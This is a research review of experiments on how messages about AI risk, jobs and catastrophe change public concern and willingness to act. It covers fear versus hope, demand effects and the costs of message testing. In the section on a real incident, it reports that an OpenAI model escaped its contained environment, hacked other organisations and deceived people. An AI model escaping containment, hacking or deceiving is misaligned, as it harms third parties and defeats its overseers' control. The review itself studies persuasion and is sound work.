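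Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Action is a different outcome from concern. A parent who already worries about chatbots may find a message about children very compelling without becoming more worried, and someone who becomes frightened of extinction may do nothing because there is nothing obvious to do.

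In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is some evidence against the claim that jobs are the best theme for mobilising people.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured opinions and willingness to act separately. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read either no statement or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and the economy. The optimistic statement promised new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows changes in percentage points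 compared with people who read no statement.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people want the government to act but had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign a petition, though the experiment could have missed a change of a point or two. Stated willingness was also a poor guide to action, since almost 43% of participants said they would sign and about 3% did, perhaps partly because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues asked participants to choose between messages, which is an even weaker indicator of action.

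The three statements were all about AI and jobs, but they changed people's demand for intervention in different directions. Thinking about the subject was not enough to increase demand. The effect depended on what the text claimed, much as it seemed to when AI Impacts listed counterarguments. This is only indirect evidence about topic exposure, because the optimistic statement contained no warning.

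Battiston and colleagues also asked which policies people preferred, and all three statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. (Their concluding discussion says that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) One would expect similar increases if thinking about the subject caused most of the effect. The same statements can therefore appear to have similar or very different effects depending on the question people are asked.

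The differences may also not last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between the groups.

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the political consultancy Blue Rose Research, combines experiments that measured how more than 1,000 videos affected support for the Democratic Party. Videos offering economic populism about AI increased support more than videos on other topics did. In the company's example, the speaker predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have responded more to the promises than to the prediction. Such a video could also increase support for the party without making viewers more worried that AI will kill them.

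### Fear and hope

A difference in emotional tone is closer to the second premise, because the researcher can keep the harm the same and measure concern about it. To do this, Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

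Afterwards, participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years. The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Of those who read the fear article, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

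If the four groups were the same size, about 6 people in the control group and 27 in the fear group chose the top rating. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. But the control group read no article, so the gap reflects the fear article's warning and reasons as well as its tone. The evidence about tone comes from how the three articles ranked against each other.

The articles ranked in a different order on regulation. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. With 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller difference that would still be useful. Johanna thinks the hope article did well partly because its readers found it more credible and had more faith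 that regulation would work.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the fear article and the hope article made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

Otto pointed out in a comment that she had used only one article per emotion, so some other property of the articles might explain the results. The fear article may have been better written or had a more alarming example. She would have needed several versions of each article to rule this out.

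The hope article described efforts to make AI safer, which are a reason to think the risk is lower. Readers who gave a lower rating may have been responding sensibly to that information rather than to a cheerful tone. Testing more articles of the same kind would not separate the two effects. To isolate the emotion, both articles would have to give the same facts about the risk and the efforts to reduce it, and differ only in tone.

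Johanna also asked people what they had felt while reading, and her analysis suggests that fear was the main reason for the higher ratings. But she randomized only which article each person read. People who had just become convinced that AI might kill them would probably feel afraid, so the conviction may have caused the fear. She calls the work highly imperfect and says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

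### A real incident

The Engagious focus groups suggest that a real event can make catastrophe seem more plausible. Engagious held sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to each line as they hear it.

In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Trust in the messenger may partly explain this, as it may for the Observatory's news items. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other organisations and deceived people. Most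 participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had regarded as conjecture seemed real to the August participants.

However, the company changed several other things between the rounds. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which gave people something familiar to compare it with, and participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes might have made the rest of the script more persuasive, and the August participants may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

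Engagious calls the effect of the incident "sizable" but does not report scores, the number of participants, or the client. Focus groups could not provide a trustworthy effect size because they are small, and these had no random assignment between the two scripts. Members also hear one another, so one person's horror may influence the others, and their responses are not independent. The dial records how people feel about a line while they hear it, which may have little to do with what they believe later.

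Even so, a real incident should probably have some effect, because it is evidence. Someone who doubts that an AI could escape from a test has a reason to reconsider after learning that one did. The sceptical forecasters said they would respond to evidence of this kind. If incidents do raise concern, that is stronger evidence against the second premise than the success of messages about jobs, because a text about an incident gives a different reason to worry about the same harm.

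Incidents may also work because they are vivid, like the victims' stories that Ward and colleagues tested. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same detailed account of an AI escaping, and tell half of them that it happened and the other half that it is a scenario. Any difference between the groups would come from being told that it happened, because the account would be equally vivid for both.

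Internet searches add a little evidence that incidents attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The 2023 statement on extinction risk that many AI experts signed had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". But a teenager's death and human extinction are different harms, so this comparison cannot show how much of the interest arose because the event was real. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting involvement.

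In the July groups, people supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident may therefore have been more useful for making people worry than for winning their support for these policies.

### Different arguments for the same harm

None of these results shows that one argument for extinction risk is more persuasive than another when both have the same tone and supporting evidence. The largest comparison of this kind may still be Scott Alexander's for Slate Star Codex, which had roughly 2,600 participants (about 1,000 were 38% of the total). He asked them to rate the likelihood of several steps in the case for AI risk, and found little evidence that any of the essays about AI risk was more persuasive than the others on any step.

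This surprised Alexander, because some essays focused on particular steps. If an essay's reasons were what persuaded readers, it should have raised their probabilities for the steps it argued for more than for the others. He suggested that people who became more convinced of AI risk in general might have raised their probabilities for every step, but he thought the data were too noisy to tell. His readers were also unusually familiar with the debate. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well, so many had probably seen each essay's main points before.

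The small AI Impacts polls provide some evidence on the other side, because the arguments that Grace and Young considered worst did badly.

No published randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared several arguments for the same AI catastrophe on a large sample. Hou and colleagues used only one packet of warnings, and Field had too few readers per text to compare the texts reliably.

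The equality claim may therefore still hold for different arguments about the same harm, if the texts have a similar tone and similar evidence. Even then it is only a reasonable guess, and the best support for it comes from Alexander's well-informed readers.

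## Why reading about a risk could raise concern whatever the argument

If different arguments for expecting the same catastrophe raise concern by similar amounts, they might contain equally good reasons, but something else the texts share may also cause most of the increase. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied several possible causes: how easily disasters come to mind, the act of imagining them, what readers infer from the source, how new the subject is, and the pressures of taking part in a study.

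Most of this research was not about AI, but it is useful here because the explanations lead to different predictions. They differ on how people will respond to a sham argument or a neutral text, whether well-informed people will respond at all, and how much of the rise in concern will remain weeks later.

### Ease of recall

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played students recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Students asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A separate group judged whether the list contained more men or women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

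An article about AI risk could raise concern by making an AI disaster easier to think of when readers answer a survey about it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing an overturned car temporarily raises a driver's estimate of the chance of an accident, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely. They offered these as experiences their readers would recognise, but did not measure either effect.

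News coverage may also affect people's sense of danger less than psychologists long assumed. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) reports that its professor Thorsten Pachur found that deaths among people they know matter more. No one has died in an AI takeover, so people have no such deaths to judge by, and news and films may matter more for this risk than for heart attacks or house fires.

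The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness question comes close to measuring ease of recall directly, since respondents have to list possible causes of extinction. Ease of recall therefore explains the rise in awareness rather well. It is a less obvious explanation for the rise in the 0-to-10 rating, because the wording of that question includes AI, which reminds everyone of it both times.

### Imagining the outcome and spelling it out

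*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of its record.

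Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This result is the closest the older literature comes to showing that reasons add nothing. However, if Carroll divided the 97 students evenly, each combination of candidate and task had only about 24 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter. Making up your own explanation may also be less persuasive than reading a good one by someone else.

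Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself, so a description that lists specific possibilities seems more likely than a vague description of the same event. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%.

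The doctors may have taken the mention of a diagnosis as a hint that it was likely, and a survey question about AI and extinction could give a similar hint. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this explanation by asking medical students about a hospital patient. Half of the students estimated the probability that he would survive his stay, and the other half estimated the probability that he would die during it. A hint should have inflated both answers and pushed their sum above 100%, but the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

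"Human extinction caused by AI" is a vague description, and each argument for AI risk spells out one way it could happen. If spelling out any of these ways raises the probability people assign to extinction, that might explain why quite different arguments have similar effects. The theory also predicts that spelling out how AI might not cause extinction lowers that probability, as seemed to happen when AI Impacts added counterarguments.

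If this explanation is right, different arguments could raise concern by nearly the same amount even if topic exposure isn't the main cause. Readers would need some account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but which account they read would hardly matter. A bare warning gives no such account, so it should raise concern less than an argument does.

A plausible account of a risk presumably raises concern more than an absurd one. Karmarkar (2022) notes that listing the causes of an outcome generally makes it seem more likely, but also cites a conflicting study. An implausible example, such as AI Impacts' text about music production, might make the whole category of risk seem less plausible.

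### What readers infer from the source

A reader who cannot follow an argument about machine goals can still notice that a professor wrote it or that CNN broadcast it. Learning that serious people are worried is a sensible reason to worry a little more, whatever their arguments are. If this is why concern rises, any two texts about AI risk from respectable sources would have similar effects.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether the stated author affects how persuasive a message is. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages on four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They varied only the stated author, telling some of the 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the message, telling others that a human policy expert had, and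 giving the rest no author. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label, and none of the differences was significant. Of the participants told that an AI was the author, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those told that a human was.

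This is better evidence of near equality than most of the AI risk studies provide. The 90% confidence intervals for the differences between labels, calculated from the published standard errors, all lie within 3 points of zero, so each pair of labels would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of that size, although they did not set it as an equivalence margin. A label could still account for up to about a quarter of the total effect. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

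An author label is a poor substitute for a trusted outlet. The human author was identified only as a numbered "policy expert" and had no reputation to lose. When readers see a warning about AI from The Economist or Stephen Hawking, they know the source and can guess how careful it usually is. The AI was also labeled an expert, so only the group without a label could show how readers respond when they are told nothing about the author's expertise.

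Whatever their label, all four messages cited sources and quoted a named person. The one about geoengineering, for example, quoted a climate scientist and cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers could therefore have inferred from the text alone that serious people agreed with the policy. The experiment suggests that an author's label adds little to a message already full of expert support. A fairer test of source inference would remove the experts from some versions of the messages.

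Learning that leading AI researchers fear extinction is much more surprising than learning that some expert wants to pay college athletes, so the source of an argument may matter more for AI risk. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports that the credibility of the message was key to raising people's perception of the risk. She did not randomly vary credibility, however, so people may have found the message credible because it had persuaded them.

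### Novelty

The first text someone reads about AI risk may give them most of the information that any text on the subject would. No well-known experiment supports this idea, but simple arithmetic shows how it would make different texts seem equally effective at raising concern.

A hypothetical reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Every serious text reports that many AI researchers are worried, and learning this triples the reader's odds. Each text also makes its own argument, which raises the odds by another fifth. Whichever text the reader sees first raises the estimate from 2% to 6.8%. The next one repeats the news and adds only its own argument, which raises the estimate to 8.1%. A study of newcomers would find that every text raises estimates by almost 5 points, while a study of people who had already read one would find a rise of little more than 1 point. Neither study would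 find a difference between the texts.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which people were unlikely to have firm views, expecting that this would make them easier to persuade. The average change they found, nearly 10 points, may therefore not be typical of persuasion on familiar subjects.

If novelty causes the rise in concern, the same article should also have less effect each year as more people hear about the risk. The effect did not shrink between the Existential Risk Observatory's two early studies, in which estimates of the probability of extinction rose by 6.8 and then by about 7.6 points. But the studies used different items, and few people named AI at the start of either one. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports much higher awareness, so repeating the original study with the same videos and articles would now be a better test.

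### Demand effects and anchoring

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to produce demand effects. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told randomly chosen participants what each study was about. Some received only a hint, while others learned the hypothesis. In one version, different groups heard opposite predictions.

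Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants an experiment's purpose made no detectable difference to the results on average. They then offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes moved the results in the expected direction, but they still found no detectable effect when they pooled all the experiments.

These findings are reassuring about experiments with random assignment and a comparison group, but much less so about the early studies of AI risk. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, demand effects could affect the results only by distorting the difference between groups, and most participants saw one version and would have had to guess what the others contained. Someone who rates their fear of AI before and after watching a frightening video can easily tell that the study is testing whether the video changed their fear.

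In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude from their review that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. The Observatory's studies had no comparison group, which is a basic part of good design.

Asking the same question twice could distort the results even with a comparison group, for example if people try to look consistent. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little sign of this and recommended asking both before and after whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* cautions that their conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

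*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Sood's argument that demand effects may be hard to find because participants barely read the material, and so don't adjust their answers to please the researcher. If that is true, it could also explain why different arguments produce similar results, since people who skim cannot respond to an argument's details.

Anchoring is a different problem, in which an estimate stays too close to the number a person starts from. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave others the same product in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, apparently because people multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

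A probability in a text on AI risk might anchor readers' own estimates. The 5% in AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion could have lowered the estimates of people who started above it, even if they were not consciously deferring to the experts. Anchoring cannot explain a rise in concern after a text that contains no numbers.

### Comparing the predictions with the results

The table gives the most natural prediction of each explanation, although with enough ingenuity one could defend others.

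| Explanation | Sham argument | Neutral AI text | Familiar audience | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of recall | Some rise, because it mentions the danger | Slight rise | Smaller rise | Mostly gone |
| Imagining or spelling out the outcome | Little change, because it describes no catastrophe | No change | Still a rise | Partly gone |
| Inference from the source | Little change, or a fall if the argument looks foolish | No change | Little change | Mostly remains |
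| Novelty | A rise only among people new to the idea | No change | Little change | Mostly remains |
| Demand effects | About the same rise as a real argument | Little change | About the same rise as among newcomers | Gone, unless the new survey creates the same pressure |
| Anchoring | No change without a number | No change without a number | Smaller change, because people have firmer estimates | Mostly gone |

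The neutral texts are evidence against the simplest form of the ease-of-recall explanation. If any reminder of AI made disaster seem more likely, people who read Hou and colleagues' neutral articles should have become slightly more worried, but they became slightly more positive. The explanation could still hold for frightening reminders alone, because an article can remind people of AI without reminding them of an AI catastrophe.

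If demand effects were the main cause, the sham argument should have done about as well as the real ones. It ranked third from the bottom, which counts against that explanation but could easily be due to chance. Concern rose only slightly after the real arguments, which also makes large demand effects unlikely in that study, unless the polls lacked whatever makes participants eager to please.

Evidence from well-informed audiences is more useful. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that people who knew the arguments well changed their views less, as both novelty and source inference predict. Demand effects could produce the same pattern if experts are less willing to give the answers they think researchers want. Spelling out the outcome predicts the pattern less clearly, because the doctors showed the effect despite their medical knowledge. But the doctors were judging a patient they had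 never met, whereas someone who has studied AI risk for years has probably spelled out the possibilities already.

The reactions of Field's AI experts are harder to explain by novelty. Many did not know basic terms from the arguments, so the reasons should have been new to them, yet their views hardly changed. They may already have known the most important news, that some prominent colleagues are afraid. If so, the warning and the people behind it matter more to newcomers than the details of the argument. Field's study is too small to be strong evidence for this, and the experts may instead have found the reasons weak.

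A direct test would give people new to the topic an anonymous warning without reasons, the same warning from a named AI researcher, or that researcher's warning with reasons. If concern rises because the idea is new, the anonymous warning should produce much of the rise. If it rises because of what readers infer from the source, adding the researcher's name should produce a large increase. If it rises because the text spells out the catastrophe, most of the rise should appear only when the text explains how the catastrophe could happen.

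### How much of the change lasts

Follow-up surveys could also separate the explanations, because their effects should fade at different speeds. After a week of work and other news, an AI disaster will come to mind less readily, so any concern due to ease of recall should fade. Demand effects depend on the situation, so they should disappear when a different researcher asks the question in an unrelated survey. Concern due to novelty could last longer, because it comes from new information. Someone who has learned that many AI researchers fear catastrophe may still know it a month later, even if they have forgotten the article.

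Some of that knowledge will fade too, and people may come across counterarguments. But a follow-up that looks exactly like the first survey could remind people of the article and revive their wish to please its sender. Researchers would do better to hide the AI questions among others and not mention the earlier study.

Otto says that about half of such effects persist, but he cites only "previous research", without naming a study, a topic or a length of time. Applying that figure to AI risk is therefore an assumption. It would leave 3.4 points of the average 6.8-point rise, but Otto doesn't say whether that much would remain after two days or after a year.

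No published study appears to have given people a text about AI catastrophe and measured their concern again weeks later. The nearest evidence comes from Battiston and colleagues, who found no differences in policy preferences two months after people read statements about AI and jobs. But if the 2,991 people who returned were spread evenly across the four groups, a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 percentage points or more on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The pessimistic statement had initially raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 points, so the follow-up could easily have missed that effect if it had halved.

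Gates's follow-up with AI researchers also came months later, but it relied on their own reports of whether the interview had affected their beliefs.

Persuasion can last in some settings. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Their later experiments suggest that evidence and reasoning caused most of the initial reduction, which would fit the idea that people keep what they learn. But those were tailored conversations about beliefs people already held, and the effect of a short article about an unfamiliar risk may not last as long.

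A follow-up on AI risk would need to be fairly large. If changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a remaining effect of 3.4 points with 80% power takes about 300 returning participants in each of two groups. Detecting half of the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts polls would take more than 8,000 per group. Even a precise finding that half the effect remains would not identify the cause by itself, because either a mixture of lasting knowledge and passing alarm or half-forgotten knowledge could produce it.

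## How much effort the choice of argument deserves

Choosing between arguments can be worth the effort even if topic exposure causes most of the rise in concern. Suppose a bare warning raises concern by 5 points, and the reasons add 1 point in the weakest argument and 4 in the strongest. Exposure then causes most of the rise in both cases, but the strongest text raises concern by 9 points and the weakest by 6.

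The fourth premise therefore depends on how much arguments differ in their effects and how much effort it takes to find a better one. The studies of AI risk are too small to measure those differences well, but researchers have measured them on a much larger scale for other subjects.

### How much message design matters in general

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each covered one choice a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story. Together they included 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

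O'Keefe and Hoeken express the difference between two versions of a message as a correlation, which is zero if both versions are equally persuasive. The median difference was 0.10, equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations. For each choice, they also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the difference should fall in 95% of similar future studies. Of the 30 intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values, so the version that is more persuasive on average will sometimes be less persuasive. The table shows six choices that writers on AI risk often face.

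| First version against second | Average correlation | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides against one side | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Story against no story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong threat against weak threat | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Vivid against pallid | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong argument against weak argument | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence against less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

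The two largest averages in this table are for argument strength and amount of evidence, which are both matters of content. This is evidence that reasons matter. But studies of argument strength usually include some arguments chosen because they are weak, so the difference in persuasive effect between two serious arguments for AI risk is probably smaller than these averages.

These are differences between the effects of messages, and a difference that psychologists call small may be large compared with a message's total effect. If people's estimates of the probability of extinction have a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points, nearly half of the 6.8-point average rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study.

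The figures may be too high because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. The original studies were also small, with a median of 161 participants, while reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780.

### Political advertisements

Advertising experiments avoid some of these problems. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned people in a new sample to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. They reported all 59 comparisons, so weak results were not left out through publication bias.

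The average advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

Coppock and his co-authors conclude that effects do not vary greatly between advertisements, which is right in absolute terms. They estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 points on opinion and 2 percentage points on voting. But each standard deviation is larger than the corresponding average effect. If these estimates are accurate, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average changed opinions more than twice as much as a typical one.

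The estimates of variation are uncertain, because tests could not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect (p = 0.09 and 0.07). Coppock and colleagues are careful not to conclude from this that the effects were the same.

During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired the company Swayable to test 617 video advertisements in 146 randomised experiments. Participants watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving.

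| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On average, the standard deviation across videos was about half the size of the average effect, so videos that were 50% better or worse than average were common. A campaign could gain a lot by picking a good video.

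But theories of persuasion were little help in picking a video. Research assistants rated the videos on features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Only one of 39 checks found a pattern that held across elections, which was that pushier videos did more to change how people felt about candidates. Even that pattern did not extend to votes. Features associated with success in 2018 were often not associated with it in 2020.

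This matters for the fourth premise because effort spent on choosing an argument can go into debating which style or theme is best, or into testing finished texts on real readers. Testing may be worthwhile even if debating whether stories beat statistics, or whether misuse is a better theme than loss of control, achieves very little. Such a test identifies the best text, which does not necessarily have the best argument.

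### Tailored messages and conversations

A campaigner could also try to give each reader a different message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on teachers expressing personal views in schools (1,819). Some of the persuasion groups read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their answers to earlier questions. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons for change.

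Most of these approaches changed people's views by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups. Tailoring the message or discussing it did not clearly work better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so a very large advantage is unlikely. But they could have missed an advantage of 1 point, which would be a quarter or more of the total effect.

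Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments similar across the groups and checked this by comparing one-sentence summaries. Their experiments therefore show that delivery made little difference when content stayed the same, but not whether different content would have made a difference.

The motivational interviews come closest to an exception. In them, the model gave no new information or arguments, and this approach often had the weakest effect. It had no significant effect on people's views on immigration. Participants thought about the subject for six turns, so this is some evidence that exposure to a topic is not enough. But the model also didn't give them a plain warning or claim, and they already knew a lot about immigration.

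### The value of picking the best of ten

The total effect of a text on a population is a product of four numbers:

total change = people reached × share who finish × average effect × persistence.

Suppose a text reaches 100,000 people, 30% of them finish it, their estimates rise by an average of 6.8 points, and half of that rise lasts. The lasting rise totals 102,000 points, or about 1 point per person reached. Only the 6.8 comes from a study, and it is a before-and-after change, so the real effect may be smaller.

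Because the numbers multiply, a 20% improvement in any of them has the same effect. A more persuasive text can therefore do less good if fewer people finish it. In Wilson's survey, the story scored 24% higher than the expert warnings but took more than twice as long to read. If the story lost more than about a fifth of the readers who would have finished the warnings, the warnings would have more effect in total. Paid participants usually read to the end, so this problem will not show up in a survey.

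How much could testing improve the average effect? Suppose a campaign writes *k* texts, tests each on *n* people and uses the one with the highest measured effect. If the true effects of the texts have a standard deviation of *τ*, and individual changes have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected gain over choosing a text at random is

gain = *m* × *τ*² / √(*τ*² + *s*²/*n*).

Here *m* is the average highest value among *k* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten texts *m* is 1.54, so with perfect measurements the gain would be 1.54 × *τ*. The term *s*²/*n* is the sampling variance, the part of the variation in measured effects that comes from chance in who took part. It lowers the gain because a mediocre text sometimes has the highest measured effect.

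The table uses ten texts and an assumed standard deviation of 15 points for individual changes.

| True standard deviation between texts | People per text | Expected gain | Gain compared with the 6.8-point average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 | 2.1 points | 31% |
| 2 points | 500 | 2.9 points | 43% |
| 0.5 points | 50 | 0.2 points | 3% |
| 0.5 points | 500 | 0.5 points | 7% |

The value of testing depends mainly on how much the texts really differ. Even a small test is useful if they differ by 2 points, but if they differ by half a point, a test with 5,000 participants improves the result by only 7%.

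Adding texts does not help much without adding participants. With 500 people in total and a true standard deviation of 2 points between texts, testing five texts gains about 1.9 points, and testing either ten or twenty gains about 2.1. The best text in a larger set is likely to be better, but the test is less likely to identify it because fewer people read each text.

### Which variation is realistic

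The Observatory's awareness scores allow a rough estimate of the true variation. In its first study, the gap between the best and worst of the ten items, less what chance would produce, suggests a true standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the 40% average. In the second study, the same calculation gives about 4 points, or a tenth of the average. If effects on estimated probability varied in the same proportions, their standard deviation would be between 0.7 and 1.7 points.

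These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they depend on the highest and lowest scores from a few small groups. The items also included videos and articles from different outlets, so texts that differed only in their argument would probably vary less.

The political advertisements could support a higher or a lower figure. Their effects varied by about half the average effect, which would be 3.4 points here. But the largest variation in Swayable's tests was only 0.03 standard deviations, which would be less than half a point. Most voters already have firm views about parties, so their responses may be a poor guide to how people respond to an unfamiliar risk.

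### Why the winner disappoints

The text that wins a test usually has a smaller true effect than the test suggests, because it won partly by chance, and that luck will not carry over to the campaign.

If 50 people read each of ten texts and the texts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring text will appear to beat the average by about 4.5 points, but its true lead will be only 2.1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the top-scoring text will still appear to lead by about 3.4 points, but its true lead will be less than 0.2.

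The top-scoring message in a campaign's test could therefore look impressive whether or not it worked better than the others. A report that one message raised concern by 10 points when the average was 7 means little without the number of messages tested and the number of people who read each one.

One remedy is to test the winner again on new people and use only the second result. Another is to multiply its measured lead by the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences:

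*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²/*n*).

With 50 people per text, this share is 47% if the true standard deviation is 2, but only 5% if it is 0.5. For the Observatory's first study, the share is about 68%, based on the rough estimates above. The top item raised awareness in 64% of people, 24 points above the average. About 68% of that lead should remain if the test is repeated, which gives a score of about 56%.

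Testing more people also helps. With 500 people per text and a true standard deviation of 2, the winner's measured lead would be about 3.2 points and its true lead 2.9.

### Testing or reaching more people

Money that a campaign spends on testing can't be spent on reaching more readers. If each test participant costs $1.57, as Wilson's strangers did, testing ten texts on 50 people each costs $785. The test is worth the money if using a more effective text adds at least as much to the campaign's total effect as spending the $785 on more readers would have.

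| True standard deviation between texts | People per text | Cost of test | Total budget at which the test breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 | $785 | $3,300 |
| 2 points | 500 | $7,850 | $26,000 |
| 0.5 points | 50 | $785 | $31,000 |
| 0.5 points | 500 | $7,850 | $124,000 |

These figures don't depend on the cost of reaching a reader, provided that each extra dollar pays for the same number of readers. They leave out the cost of writing ten good texts, which could easily exceed the cost of the small test. They also assume that a text's lead in a survey carries over to ordinary readers.

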